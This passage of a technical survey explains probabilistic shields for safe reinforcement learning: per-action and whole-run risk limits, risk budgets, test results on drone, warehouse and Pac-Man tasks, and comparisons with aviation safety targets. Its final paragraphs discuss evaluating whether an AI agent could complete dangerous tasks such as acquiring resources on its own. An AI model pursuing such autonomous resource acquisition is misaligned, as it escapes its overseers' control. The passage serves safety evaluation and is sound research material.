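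| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shielded agents scored far better in every maze. In the largest one they almost never won, but they survived long enough to collect many more dots. Every game the agent didn't win ended with a ghost catching it, so even in the smallest maze the shielded agent was caught in about one game in six. Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three and four ghosts to the shield's horizon, because a shield that looks ten steps ahead can't prevent the agent from being surrounded before it clears the maze. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may also have contributed, since the best escape from one ghost can lead straight to another.

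In the second test, a forklift had to carry packages from warehouse shelves to the exit without hitting other forklifts. It earned 20 points for loading a package, 20 for delivering it and 500 for completing the job, and it lost 500 for a collision. The researchers varied how much of the warehouse the shield covered, and the shield intervened only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest.

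| Crossings shielded | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −186 | −27.6 | 303 | 420 |
| Runs completed | 16% | 31% | 59% | 71% |

Shielding additional crossings made very little difference. A designer with limited computing time can therefore get most of the benefit by shielding the few places where accidents are likely, at least in a warehouse like this one.

Both tests compare a δ-shield with no shield. They show that the shield helps an agent early in training, when it would otherwise collide with ghosts and forklifts, but not that a relative limit works better than a fixed one. They also do not support any particular bound on the risk, since up to 29 per cent of runs ended in a collision even with the most extensive shield in the table.

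### Shields that reweight actions

The ε rule and the δ-shield both sort actions into allowed and forbidden ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) object to this sorting because they see safety as "a matter of degree and risk rather than something absolute". Their example is a car that detects obstacles with noisy sensors, which may report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8. A shield that accepts only yes or no has to round this to "obstacle", and it would treat a reading of 0.99 the same way.

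Their probabilistic logic shield keeps the number. A short program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities, combines the sensor readings with rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". With an obstacle probability of 0.8, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield then changes the agent's policy π into a new policy π⁺:

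π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would choose a, P(safe | s, a) is the probability that a is safe, and P_π(safe | s) is the average of these safety probabilities under the agent's own policy. Actions safer than this average become more likely, and less safe actions become less likely.

Suppose the unshielded car accelerates or brakes with probability 0.5 each, and braking is always safe. The average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. With the shield, the car accelerates with probability 0.5 × 0.28/0.64, or about 0.22, and brakes with probability 0.78. Its risk falls from 0.36 to about 0.16. Yang and colleagues prove that, according to the safety model, the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state.

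But this guarantees much less than a limit would. The car in the example still accelerates more than one time in five, and if every option were dangerous, the shield would still pick among them. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024), which extends the method to several agents, presents this as an advantage when the safety rule is soft, because agents can learn from the unsafe actions they occasionally take.

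The formula also lets the agent train through the shield. Many learning algorithms adjust a neural network in small steps, each in the direction that increases the expected reward. To find that direction, they must calculate how a small change in the network changes the action probabilities. The formula for π⁺ is smooth, so they can do this for the shielded policy.

When a shield rejects actions, designers often update the network as if its own policy had produced the action that the shield finally accepted. Yang and colleagues point out that this mismatch can leave the agent with a worse policy than necessary, even if the shield has perfect information. The convergence result of Alshiekh and colleagues doesn't cover such updates, because it requires the algorithm to learn in the shielded MDP. The method of Yang and colleagues converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is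 perfect. It also adds a penalty of −log P(safe | s), calculated for the shielded policy, to discourage unsafe behaviour that the shield still lets through. Since the program rates every available action, the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

Yang and colleagues compared their agents with unshielded ones and with agents behind a shield that rejects actions. The agents had to collect stars among fires, play a version of Pac-Man, and drive a racing car without leaving the track. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every test five times. With noisy sensors, Yang and colleagues' agents broke the safety rule 51.3 per cent less than the unshielded agents and 24.5 per cent less than those behind the rejecting shield. Their returns were 4.5 and 6.5 per cent higher, respectively. The sensors were more than 99 per cent accurate, so even a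 little noise matters if a shield has to round each reading to a definite yes or no.

However, the new agents had a similar advantage over the rejecting shield when the sensors were perfect, with 25.7 per cent fewer violations, so noise can't explain all of it. On the race track, the rejecting shield even caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the sensors, which detect the grass beside the track but not the car's momentum. The rejecting shield relied on them completely, while the other agents could also learn from their mistakes. This result reflects the poor safety model as much as the difference between rejecting actions and reweighting them.

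In most of these tests, the shield looked only one step ahead. In Pac-Man, looking three steps ahead reduced the normalised number of violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and slightly increased the return. But evaluating the shield's program once took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.01, and with four steps it took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) mentions the same problem and adds that rules about several future steps can be cumbersome to write.

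### Four chances to fail

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of limiting the risk of each action. They illustrate it with an MDP in which an agent moves through states S0 to S4 in order. In each of the first four states, the agent can choose action A, which always takes it to the next state, or action B, which takes it to a bad state with probability 0.1 and to the next state otherwise. The probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps must be at most 0.1. Any policy that takes B at most once meets this target.

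Under the ε rule with ε = 0.1, the shield allows B in each state from S0 to S3. In S0, the agent can take B and then A three times, so the minimal risk after B is exactly 0.1. If the agent survives and reaches S1, it can take B and then A twice, again with a risk of 0.1. The same reasoning applies in S2 and S3. An agent that earns more reward for B will take it every time, and it fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

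The shield's calculations are all correct. After each B, the agent can continue without further risk, but nothing makes it do so. A smaller ε doesn't help, because the shield never allows B when ε is below 0.1, even though taking it once would be acceptable, and always allows it when ε is 0.1 or higher.

The survey asks what a shield should do when the agent wants to take B in S1, and considers three options:

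1. Allow B, because the agent can still keep the risk from here on within the limit.
2. Allow B only if the agent did not take it in S0.
3. Forbid B.

Könighofer and colleagues allow B. Forbidding it works in this MDP, where A is always available, but they warn that the same approach can block every action in other MDPs, even when safe policies exist. Jansen and colleagues discuss a strict rule with the same problem. The rule allows an action only if the risk would be acceptable even if the agent made the worst possible choices afterward. In the four-step example, this rule would forbid even A in S0, because an agent that then took B three times would fail with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

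Making the decision depend on what happened in S0 would meet the target. Methods that do this compute what are called permissive policies, and the survey raises two objections to them. These policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. A drone that took B in S0 and reached S1 is undamaged, and its future looks exactly like that of a drone that took A, so it may seem arbitrary to give the two drones different options.

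The argument about survived risks is convincing for a single drone that has reached S1, because what might have happened in S0 can no longer harm it. It is less convincing for an operator who sends out 1,000 drones and has promised that at most about 100 will crash. If every drone takes B at each step, the operator should expect to lose about 344. The promise covered all the drones at take-off, including those that would crash in S0, so the risk in S0 has to count. The other objection, that such shields are conservative and hard to compute, is practical, and better algorithms could weaken it.

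Experiments with the additive δ-shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* show that how much the gap matters depends on the agent and the task. In one drone task, the shield reduced the reward-seeking agent's probability of a crash from 0.912 to 0.139, below the target of 0.2 for the whole run. In the strictest test of the battery task, the target was 0.01, but the shield allowed every action of the reward-seeking agent, which failed with probability 0.479, the same as without a shield. A shield can rule out such cases only if it takes into account the risks the agent has already run.

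## The case for a risk limit on the whole run

If an operator promises that at most 10 per cent of flights will crash, the shield must keep the total crash probability of each flight at or below ν = 0.1 for every policy it allows. A limit on each action doesn't achieve this, as the four-step example showed.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues use a small example to prove that a shield cannot both enforce a risk limit on the whole run and be as permissive as the zero-risk shield, even if it remembers the run so far.

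### Two branches that break the bound together

The example has five states: a start, a left branch, a right branch, a safe end and a bad state. The only action at the start leads to the left or the right branch, with probability 0.5 each. In each branch the agent can take a safe action, which leads to the safe end, or a fatal one, which leads to the bad state. The bound is ν = 0.5.

An agent that takes the fatal action in only one branch, left or right, reaches the bad state with probability 0.5, so it meets the bound. An agent that takes it in both branches is certain to reach the bad state.

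A shield that leaves every safe policy unchanged must allow the fatal action in the left branch, because the left-only agent takes it there, and in the right branch, because the right-only agent takes it there. It therefore also allows the agent that takes the fatal action in both branches. When this agent reaches the left branch, it has done exactly what the left-only agent would have done, so the shield cannot tell them apart. The same is true of the right-only agent in the right branch. To stop the agent that takes the fatal action in both, the shield must restrict the action in at least one branch, and it then interferes with an agent that was within the bound.

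The same conflict arises at every other bound strictly between 0 and 1, with suitable probabilities. For ν = 0.1, the start can lead to each branch with probability 0.1 and otherwise straight to the safe end. One fatal action then gives a risk of 0.1, which the bound allows, but two give a risk of 0.2. For ν = 0.9, the start can lead to each branch with probability 0.1 and to the bad state with probability 0.8. At ν = 0 there is no conflict, because neither fatal action is acceptable on its own.

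The bound covers every way a run could go, but the shield observes only the choices the agent makes in the current run, so a longer memory or a faster computer wouldn't help. A designer with the finished policy and the model could calculate the risk before take-off, but a shield has to work without access to the policy.

### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

Heck and colleagues therefore look for shields that give up part of one requirement. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere outside the run that the shield observes. Along this run it adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, and it allows the next choice as long as

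Σ Pr(h_k) · (R(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)) ≤ ν − V_min(s_0).

Here h_k is the run up to step k, Pr(h_k) is its probability, s_k is the state at that point, and d_k is the agent's choice there. R(s_k, d_k) is the minimal risk that remains after the choice, this time without a horizon. If the agent randomises, d_k is a set of probabilities for the actions and R is an average, so the shield needs these probabilities as well as the action the agent takes. When a choice would push the sum over the limit, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

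In the four-step example with ν = 0.1, the shield lets the agent take B once, in any of the four states. Taking B in S0 adds 0.1 to the run's risk, which reaches the limit. A second B in S1 would add another 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. If the agent takes A in S0 instead, it can still take B in S1, S2 or S3.

That works because an agent that doesn't randomise has only one way of surviving in this example. In the five-state example, the fatal action in the left branch adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the risk, which the shield allows. The shield makes the same calculation in the right branch, so it allows an agent that takes the fatal action in both. Randomising causes the same problem in the four-step example. An agent that chooses between A and B by coin toss in S0, always takes B in S1 and then plays safe fails with probability 0.145. The shield allows this because it keeps a separate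 tally of risk for each result of the toss.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible everywhere outside the observed run. It starts from V_max, the highest probability of reaching a bad state under any policy. A cautious choice lowers this worst-case probability, and the shield adds the reduction, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point, to the agent's credit. The agent may take a risk only once its credit reaches V_max(s_0) − ν.

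In the four-step example, V_max is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.344, so the agent needs a credit of 0.244. Taking A earns 0.073 in S0, 0.081 in S1 and 0.09 in S2, which adds up to the required 0.244. The agent can therefore take B in S3, but only after choosing A three times. In the five-state example, this shield never allows the fatal action in either branch, because it always assumes that the agent would have taken it in the other branch.

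The optimistic shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, because a safe policy's extra risk, added up over all branches, is at most ν − V_min(s_0), and a single run accounts for only part of that total. But the shield's safety guarantee is weak. Whatever the agent does in a run, some safe policy could have done the same up to that point, but the agent's own policy may still break the bound.

The pessimistic shield, by contrast, makes every shielded policy safe, because the credit from one run is enough to bring the worst case down to ν. Its guarantee of permissiveness is weak because it ensures only that, whenever the shield interferes, some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far.

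The δ-shield from the previous section has neither of these weak guarantees. If the most dangerous action in an MDP leads to the bad state with probability exactly ν, every policy is safe, but the δ-shield still blocks that action when a risk-free one is available. Heck and colleagues also construct MDPs in which the δ-shield allows an action that no safe policy could take.

### Choosing which policies to allow

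In the five-state example, a shield can allow the fatal action in the left branch and forbid it in the right. This shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would break the bound. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. The shield that does the reverse is also saturated. So is one that allows the fatal action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, since the total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. These shields allow different sets of policies, and none is more permissive than the others.

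A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every bound, but Heck and colleagues know of no general algorithm for computing one. Someone also has to decide which branch to allot the risk to.

An older method leaves this decision to the designer. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) compute a multi-strategy, which lists the allowed actions for each state so that every policy that keeps to the lists meets the requirement. The designer sets a penalty for removing each action, based on how much its loss would matter, and the program searches for the lists with the lowest total penalty. If the penalty for removing the fatal action is 2 on the left and 1 on the right, the program keeps it on the left.

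In the paper's example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. It must reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. The controller can therefore allow both directions at the start, but after a move east it must allow only south. The method handles a bound on risk in the same way, by counting arrival in a bad state as a cost of 1.

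Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the best lists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large model. Their optimisation method, mixed-integer linear programming, finds increasingly permissive solutions as it runs, so a designer can stop it early and use the best one so far. A more basic limitation is that the lists depend only on the current state. In the four-step example with ν = 0.1, they can include B in only one of the four states, and the designer must choose that state in advance.

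Heck and colleagues let the agent's own behaviour decide. Their offline shield starts from a log of earlier runs, which records each history and what the agent chose at that point:

1. Begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log.
3. Calculate the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed this choice.
4. If this risk is at most ν, allow the choice from now on. Otherwise leave the shield as it was.

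Suppose the log of the five-state example contains the fatal action on the left, followed by the fatal action on the right. Allowing the first gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, so the shield accepts it. Allowing the second as well would raise the worst-case risk to 1, so the shield rejects it. If the order were reversed, the shield would accept the action on the right and reject the one on the left. In either case, its decisions on the log entries match those of some saturated shield, and it approaches that shield as the log grows.

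Because the order of choices matters, an agent that explores at random can use up the risk bound on choices it will later have no use for. Heck and colleagues suggest putting another shield in front of this one to filter what enters the log early on.

Their online shield needs no log. It starts by allowing only the safest actions and updates itself after every run. When the agent first proposes a risky action, the shield blocks it, then checks after the run whether it can allow the action in future. The update has to wait because switching shields during a run can break the risk bound, even though each shield is safe on its own. If the shield updated immediately and the first run entered the left branch, allowing the fatal action there would keep the calculated risk within the bound, so the shield would allow it. The same would happen in the right branch, so the first run would be certain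 to fail.

### How much the safe shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on the four tasks described earlier: the slippery corridor, the device with a limited battery, and a smaller and a larger drone delivery. The models range from 15 states for the corridor to about 87,000 for the larger drone task. The offline shields used logs of one million steps. Each table cell gives the risk of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

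| Task and agent | ν | Risk with no shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, reward-seeking | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% |
| Corridor, cautious | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 41% | 0.100; 41% |
| Smaller drone task, reward-seeking | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
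| Larger drone task, reward-seeking | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |
| Smaller drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% | 0; 72% |

In the battery task, the δ-shield again blocked nothing. The online shield kept to the bound and allowed 84 per cent of actions, compared with 77 per cent for the zero-risk shield. In the corridor, the δ-shield was as strict as the zero-risk shield, while the online and offline shields allowed about twenty times as many of the cautious agent's actions.

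However, 0.479 and 0.047 are not strictly comparable. Heck and colleagues calculated the δ-shield's risk from the model but estimated the online shield's from simulated runs of 50 steps. They simulated the optimistic shield in the same way, and its measured risk in the battery task was only about 0.16 even though it blocked nothing. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from the short runs. The offline shield's risk of 0.050 is a fairer comparison with the δ-shield's, because both were calculated from the model.

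The safe shields sometimes gain nothing over the zero-risk shield. In the smaller drone task, both treated the random agent just as the zero-risk shield did, although the bound of 0.2 allowed much more risk. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history, so a log of past runs is of little use for the next one. A version of the offline shield that looks only at the current state allowed 81 per cent of this agent's actions, at a risk of 0.027. But in the corridor, it allowed only 2 per cent of the cautious agent's actions, while the full offline shield allowed 41 per cent.

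In the larger drone task, the δ-shield stayed below the bound and still allowed more of the reward-seeking agent's actions than either safe shield. A designer can't count on this when the agent's policy is unknown.

The optimistic and pessimistic shields were less useful in practice. The pessimistic one allowed almost exactly what the zero-risk shield allowed. The optimistic one guarantees only that each run looks as though it could come from a safe policy, which evidently gives little protection when the policy isn't safe. In the larger drone task, it let the random agent fail with probability 0.785 under a bound of 0.01.

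All the shields were fast enough for tasks of this size. On a single processor core, including simulation time, the zero-risk shield handled between 2,200 and 2,900 decisions per second, the offline shield between 1,600 and 2,300, and the online shield between 700 and 1,800. The online shield slows down on long runs because it has more history to process. In the smaller drone task, its speed fell from 2,200 decisions per second on 10-step runs to about 300 on 200-step runs. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory.

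### Letting the agent divide a risk budget

The shield's difficulty in the five-state example is that it doesn't know what the agent would do in the other branch. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent declare this in advance, in the form of a risk budget. The run starts with a budget of ν. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also states what its remaining budget will be in each state where it might end up. The shield enforces two rules:

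- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- The budget in each next state must be at least β, an upper bound on the minimal risk V_min in that state.

Suppose the drone is in 3A, on the map with buildings in 5A, 5B and 5C, and has a risk budget of 0.02. If it flies north, it reaches 3B with probability 0.95, and the wind pushes it into 4B with probability 0.05. Even the safest action in 4B has a risk of 0.05, so 4B needs a budget of at least 0.05. This uses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the drone's budget and leaves 0.0175 for 3B. Since the drone reaches 3B with probability 0.95, its budget there can be as high as 0.0175/0.95, or about 0.018. The drone could also reserve a budget of 0.2 for 4B so that it can take more risk there. That would use 0.01, and the budget in 3B could then be at most about 0.011.

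Flying east from 3A has a minimal risk of 0.095, so a drone with a budget of 0.02 can't do this every time. But the first rule also covers randomised choices, where it applies to the average over the actions. The drone may therefore fly east with a probability of up to about 0.19 and north otherwise, if it acts as safely as possible afterwards.

The budget also limits how often the agent can take B in the four-step example. If the agent starts with a budget of 0.1 and takes B in S0, it reaches the bad state with probability 0.1. The budget in that state must be 1, because V_min is 1 there. This uses up the whole initial budget, so the agent arrives in S1 with a budget of zero and has to take A from then on. With an initial budget of 0.19, it would arrive in S1 with (0.19 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.1, enough for exactly one more B.

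The second rule keeps the agent from reaching a state with a budget that no action can satisfy. It requires an upper bound on V_min because the usual computation starts from zero and works upwards. If it stops early, the values are too low, and a drone might enter 4B with a budget of 0.04 when even the safest action needs 0.05. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method that also approaches V_min from above. It gives a β for which every state has at least one action whose average β over the next states is no higher than the state's own β. An agent that follows both rules therefore always has a permitted action.

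The shield is safe because the budget, averaged over all possible runs, never increases, so after any number of steps the average is at most ν. Every run that has reached a bad state has a budget of 1. If more than a fraction ν of runs had reached one, the average would be above ν, which the first rule makes impossible. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so the bound applies during training as well as afterwards.

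Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β equals V_min, the best policy behind the shield earns as much reward as the best of all safe policies, including those that depend on the whole history. This is because any safe policy can pass through the shield by outputting, for each next state, the risk it will actually take from there. If β is slightly too high, the agent may lose some reward, but the loss shrinks to zero as β approaches V_min, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below ν.

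*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that an extended version of the budget shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because Heck and colleagues consider shields that receive only the agent's choices of actions, while the budget shield also receives a declared budget for each branch, including those the run won't enter. In the five-state example, the left-only agent declares a budget of 1 for the left branch and 0 for the right, which averages 0.5. The right-only agent declares the opposite. An agent that wants to take the fatal action in both branches would have to declare 1 for each, which the shield rejects at the start.

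So the theorem still applies to an agent that cannot declare budgets, such as a finished policy from another supplier. Someone would have to work out the budgets from the policy and the model before the shield could leave the policy's actions unchanged. An agent that is still learning benefits from declaring budgets, because it can learn to use its allowed risk where doing so earns the most reward. That choice doesn't depend on the designer's penalties or on the order of entries in a log.

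A simpler way to limit the total risk is to fix an allowance for each step. *RECREG* (2026) lets the agent act freely at a step only if a safe backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk below that step's allowance. The risk of the whole run is then at most the sum of the allowances. This method needs no budget splits, but it leaves some of the allowed risk unused when the allowances don't match the agent's needs. With four equal allowances of 0.025, the agent in the four-step example could never take B. *ProSh* (2025) keeps the budgets but replaces the known model with learned estimates, so its two budget rules hold only approximately.

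### Tests of the budget shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on six simulated tasks with bounds between 0.001 and 0.05. They compared it with PPO alone and with two methods that learn to respect a risk limit without a shield. PPO-Lagrangian adds a risk penalty and adjusts the penalty's size during training. CPO is designed to keep each policy update within the limit.

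In two of the tasks, the agent has to cross a grid of 20 by 20 cells without falling into lava. Each move has a 0.04 probability of going in a random other direction, and the risk over the whole run must stay below 0.01. PPO alone almost immediately learned to go straight ahead, which is the shortest route but too dangerous. With the shield, the agent had to find a bridge in one version and a way around the lava in the other. Learning took much longer, but the agent eventually earned close to the maximum reward in both. In the other tasks, the shield slowed learning only slightly, and no task needed more than 100,000 steps.

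The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and a bound of 0.01. The shield's model had more than 100,000 states, even without the coins.

The shielded agents stayed within the bound throughout training in every task, as the proof implies. But in the task where the agent manages a buffer of video data, the bound was 0.001, and a training run of 25,000 steps contained only about 625 episodes, too few to measure such a small risk.

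The comparison of rewards is more informative. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also learned to respect the limits, but neither earned a good reward in any of the tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the strict limits were slowing both methods down, so they ran further tests with a bound of 0.5. CPO then found the best policy in the video task and in the simplest grid world, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian still failed in both. In the lava tasks, neither method converged within a million steps. But the shield had an advantage in all these tests because it was given the exact probabilities of every transition that matters for safety, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to learn about the danger from experience.

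## What "safe with probability 0.9" means in practice

"Safe with probability 0.9" can mean that a shield keeps a drone's crash risk at or below 0.1 on each flight, at each step, or in total over ten flights. The table compares these three guarantees for flights of 20 steps, assuming that the risks are independent and that the crash risk is as high as each guarantee allows.

| What the 0.9 covers | Risk per step | Chance of one flight without a crash | Chance of ten flights without a crash |
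|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.1 | 0.12 | less than one in a billion |
| One flight | 0.0053 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Ten flights | 0.00053 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The 0.35 is 0.9¹⁰, so an operator who promises 0.9 per flight is more likely than not to have at least one crash in ten flights. The per-step risk r in the second row solves (1 − r)²⁰ = 0.9.

Dividing 0.1 by 20 gives almost the same limit, 0.005, and doesn't require the risks to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). *RECREG* uses this division for episodes of fixed length. *CENTRY* (2026), which presents a model for monitoring the risks of AI systems, divides the total among three components of risk as well as among the steps. A total of 0.1 over 20 steps then leaves about 0.0017 for each component at each step. *CENTRY* notes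 that an even split is easy to use but may be inefficient, and recommends uneven allowances where better information is available.

The total risk that a per-step limit allows also depends on how long each step lasts. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) applies Boole's inequality to a robot's whole trip and plots the resulting bound for several sampling rates. If a drone's flight consists of 20 one-second steps, a limit of 0.005 per step allows a total risk of 0.1. With half-second steps and the same limit, the flight has 40 steps and the allowed risk is 0.2.

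Crashes are often not independent. Suppose a software update has a 0.1 probability of containing a fault that crashes every drone, and the drones are otherwise perfectly safe. Each flight is then safe with probability 0.9, and the probability that ten flights are all safe is also 0.9. But an operator with 1,000 drones has a 0.1 probability of losing all of them. The expected loss is 100 drones, the same as with independent crashes, but a company that could replace 100 drones might not survive losing 1,000.

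### Why designers set a horizon

We cannot guarantee that a drone will stay safe forever, even with probability 0.9, if every step carries at least some fixed risk of a crash. If a drone that has survived so far crashes at the next step with probability at least c > 0, it survives n steps with probability at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, however small c is. The motor mentioned earlier fails once in 100,000 steps on average, so the probability of a failure reaches one half after about 69,000 steps and 99.995 per cent after a million.

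Könighofer and colleagues therefore set a horizon, which can be the length of the mission or just the time a safety procedure takes. If landing takes 15 steps, for example, a 15-step horizon is long enough to check whether the drone can still land safely.

But a horizon shorter than the flight leaves out part of the flight's risk. If a 200-step flight has a risk of 0.03 in each 20-step stretch, its total risk is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.26. A shield that limits the risk of each action checks only the next 20 steps each time, and doesn't lower the limit to account for risks the drone has already taken.

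Failure becomes certain in the long run unless the risk at each step shrinks fast enough. A drone whose risks of crashing at successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on survives n steps with probability 1/(n + 1), so it eventually crashes with probability one. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of survival never falls below one half. In general, when every risk is below 1, the drone has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum of the risks is finite.

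*RECREG* uses this fact for infinite runs. The designer chooses a series of allowances that sum to at most the total bound, such as 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on for a bound of 0.1. After 20 steps, the allowance is below one in a million. Other series can shrink more slowly, but their allowances must still approach zero. The exception therefore suits a system that can eventually reach a state with no further risk, such as a drone that can land. It doesn't help a drone that must stay in the air with a motor that might fail at any moment.

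### Why a little risk earned more

In the windy-drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the agents with ε = 0.03 and 0.05 earned more reward than both the unshielded agent, which flew through the narrow gap, and the agent with ε = 0, which flew all the way around the buildings.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Let a delivery be worth 1, a crash −1 and each step −0.01:

| Route | Steps | Crash risk | Expected reward |
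|---|---|---|---|
| Through the narrow gap | 10 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Slightly wider path | 12 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Around the buildings | 30 | 0 | 0.70 |

With ε = 0, the agent can't use the middle route, so even perfect learning leaves it with a lower reward. The unshielded agent could have flown the middle route. A shield only removes options, so it can't raise the highest possible reward. The unshielded agent's lower reward must therefore come from learning, which left it on a worse route when training ended. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the two more permissive shields kept most of the agent's flexibility while sparing it from exploring routes that were too risky.

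The demonstration can't show that a risk of 0.03 is acceptable, because the reward includes only what the designer put into it. If the penalty for a crash were 20 instead of 1, the middle route in the table would score only 0.25, and the detour would be the best of the three.

### Research bounds and aviation targets

Researchers usually test shields with bounds far above what a passenger would accept. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* uses values of ν between 0.01 and 0.2, each for a whole run of any length. For comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers of large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), limits the probability of a failure with catastrophic effects to the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour.

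A drone's risk of 0.01 on a half-hour flight and the FAA's figure measure different things, so the ratio between them is misleading. The drone's risk is about 0.02 per hour, which is 20 million times the FAA's figure.

The FAA's figure comes from the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulator put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight hour and attributed roughly a tenth of such accidents to the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking this total directly was impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A shield's bound covers every way of reaching a bad state, so its closer counterpart is the 10⁻⁷ for all systems.

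The units differ too. The FAA's probability is an average per flight hour, normally the risk of a typical flight divided by its length in hours. Many benchmark tasks consist of steps with no stated duration, so nobody can convert their bounds into risks per hour. The harms also range from several deaths in the FAA's case to a simulated agent falling into a pit or a device running out of battery.

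The most important difference is that the FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. It tells manufacturers to assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the failure isn't catastrophic. This resembles the worst-case reasoning behind zero-risk shields, with an opponent who may break one part per flight. Probabilities matter mainly for combinations of failures. Even there, a calculated value below 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience indicates the failure can happen. The FAA also accepts results up to three times the limit and states that its figures are not goals for accident rates.

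### What it costs to test a bound

An operator who doesn't trust the model can test the drone instead. If each flight crashes with probability p, then n independent flights all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is at most p, the operator needs enough successful flights to bring this value to 0.05 or below. For p = 0.1, that takes 29 flights without a crash, since 28 give 0.052 and 29 give 0.047.

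| Claim | Flights needed, all without a crash |
|---|---|
| Safe with probability 0.9 | 29 |
| Safe with probability 0.99 | 299 |
| Safe with probability 0.999 | 2,995 |

For a risk limit p, the number of failure-free flights needed is roughly 3/p, so a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many flights. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

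Engineers can avoid such tests when a catastrophe requires several failures at once. If two parts each fail with a probability of about 3 in 100,000 per hour, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻⁹. Around 100,000 hours of testing without a failure would support the figure for each part. But if the same leak or software error can disable both parts, the probability that both fail may be thousands of times higher. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent.

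A short test can easily reject a good drone. A drone with a true risk of 0.05, half of what the claim allows, completes 29 flights without a crash only 23 per cent of the time. The test plan has to allow for failures in advance, because even a dangerous drone would eventually complete 29 flights in a row if the operator kept flying it. For example, 46 flights with at most one crash also support a probability of 0.9.

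Even a perfect test record can support very different claims. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources on its own. The evaluators divide the task into stages, start the agent at each stage several times and record whether it gets through. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The evaluators want to conclude, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that its probability of completing the task is at most 0.01.

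If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and this record supports the conclusion for up to 169 attempts by one method of calculation and 185 by another. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only one success at each of the four stages, and the same record supports the conclusion for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the chance of success in real use never exceeds the chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests can't confirm this assumption.

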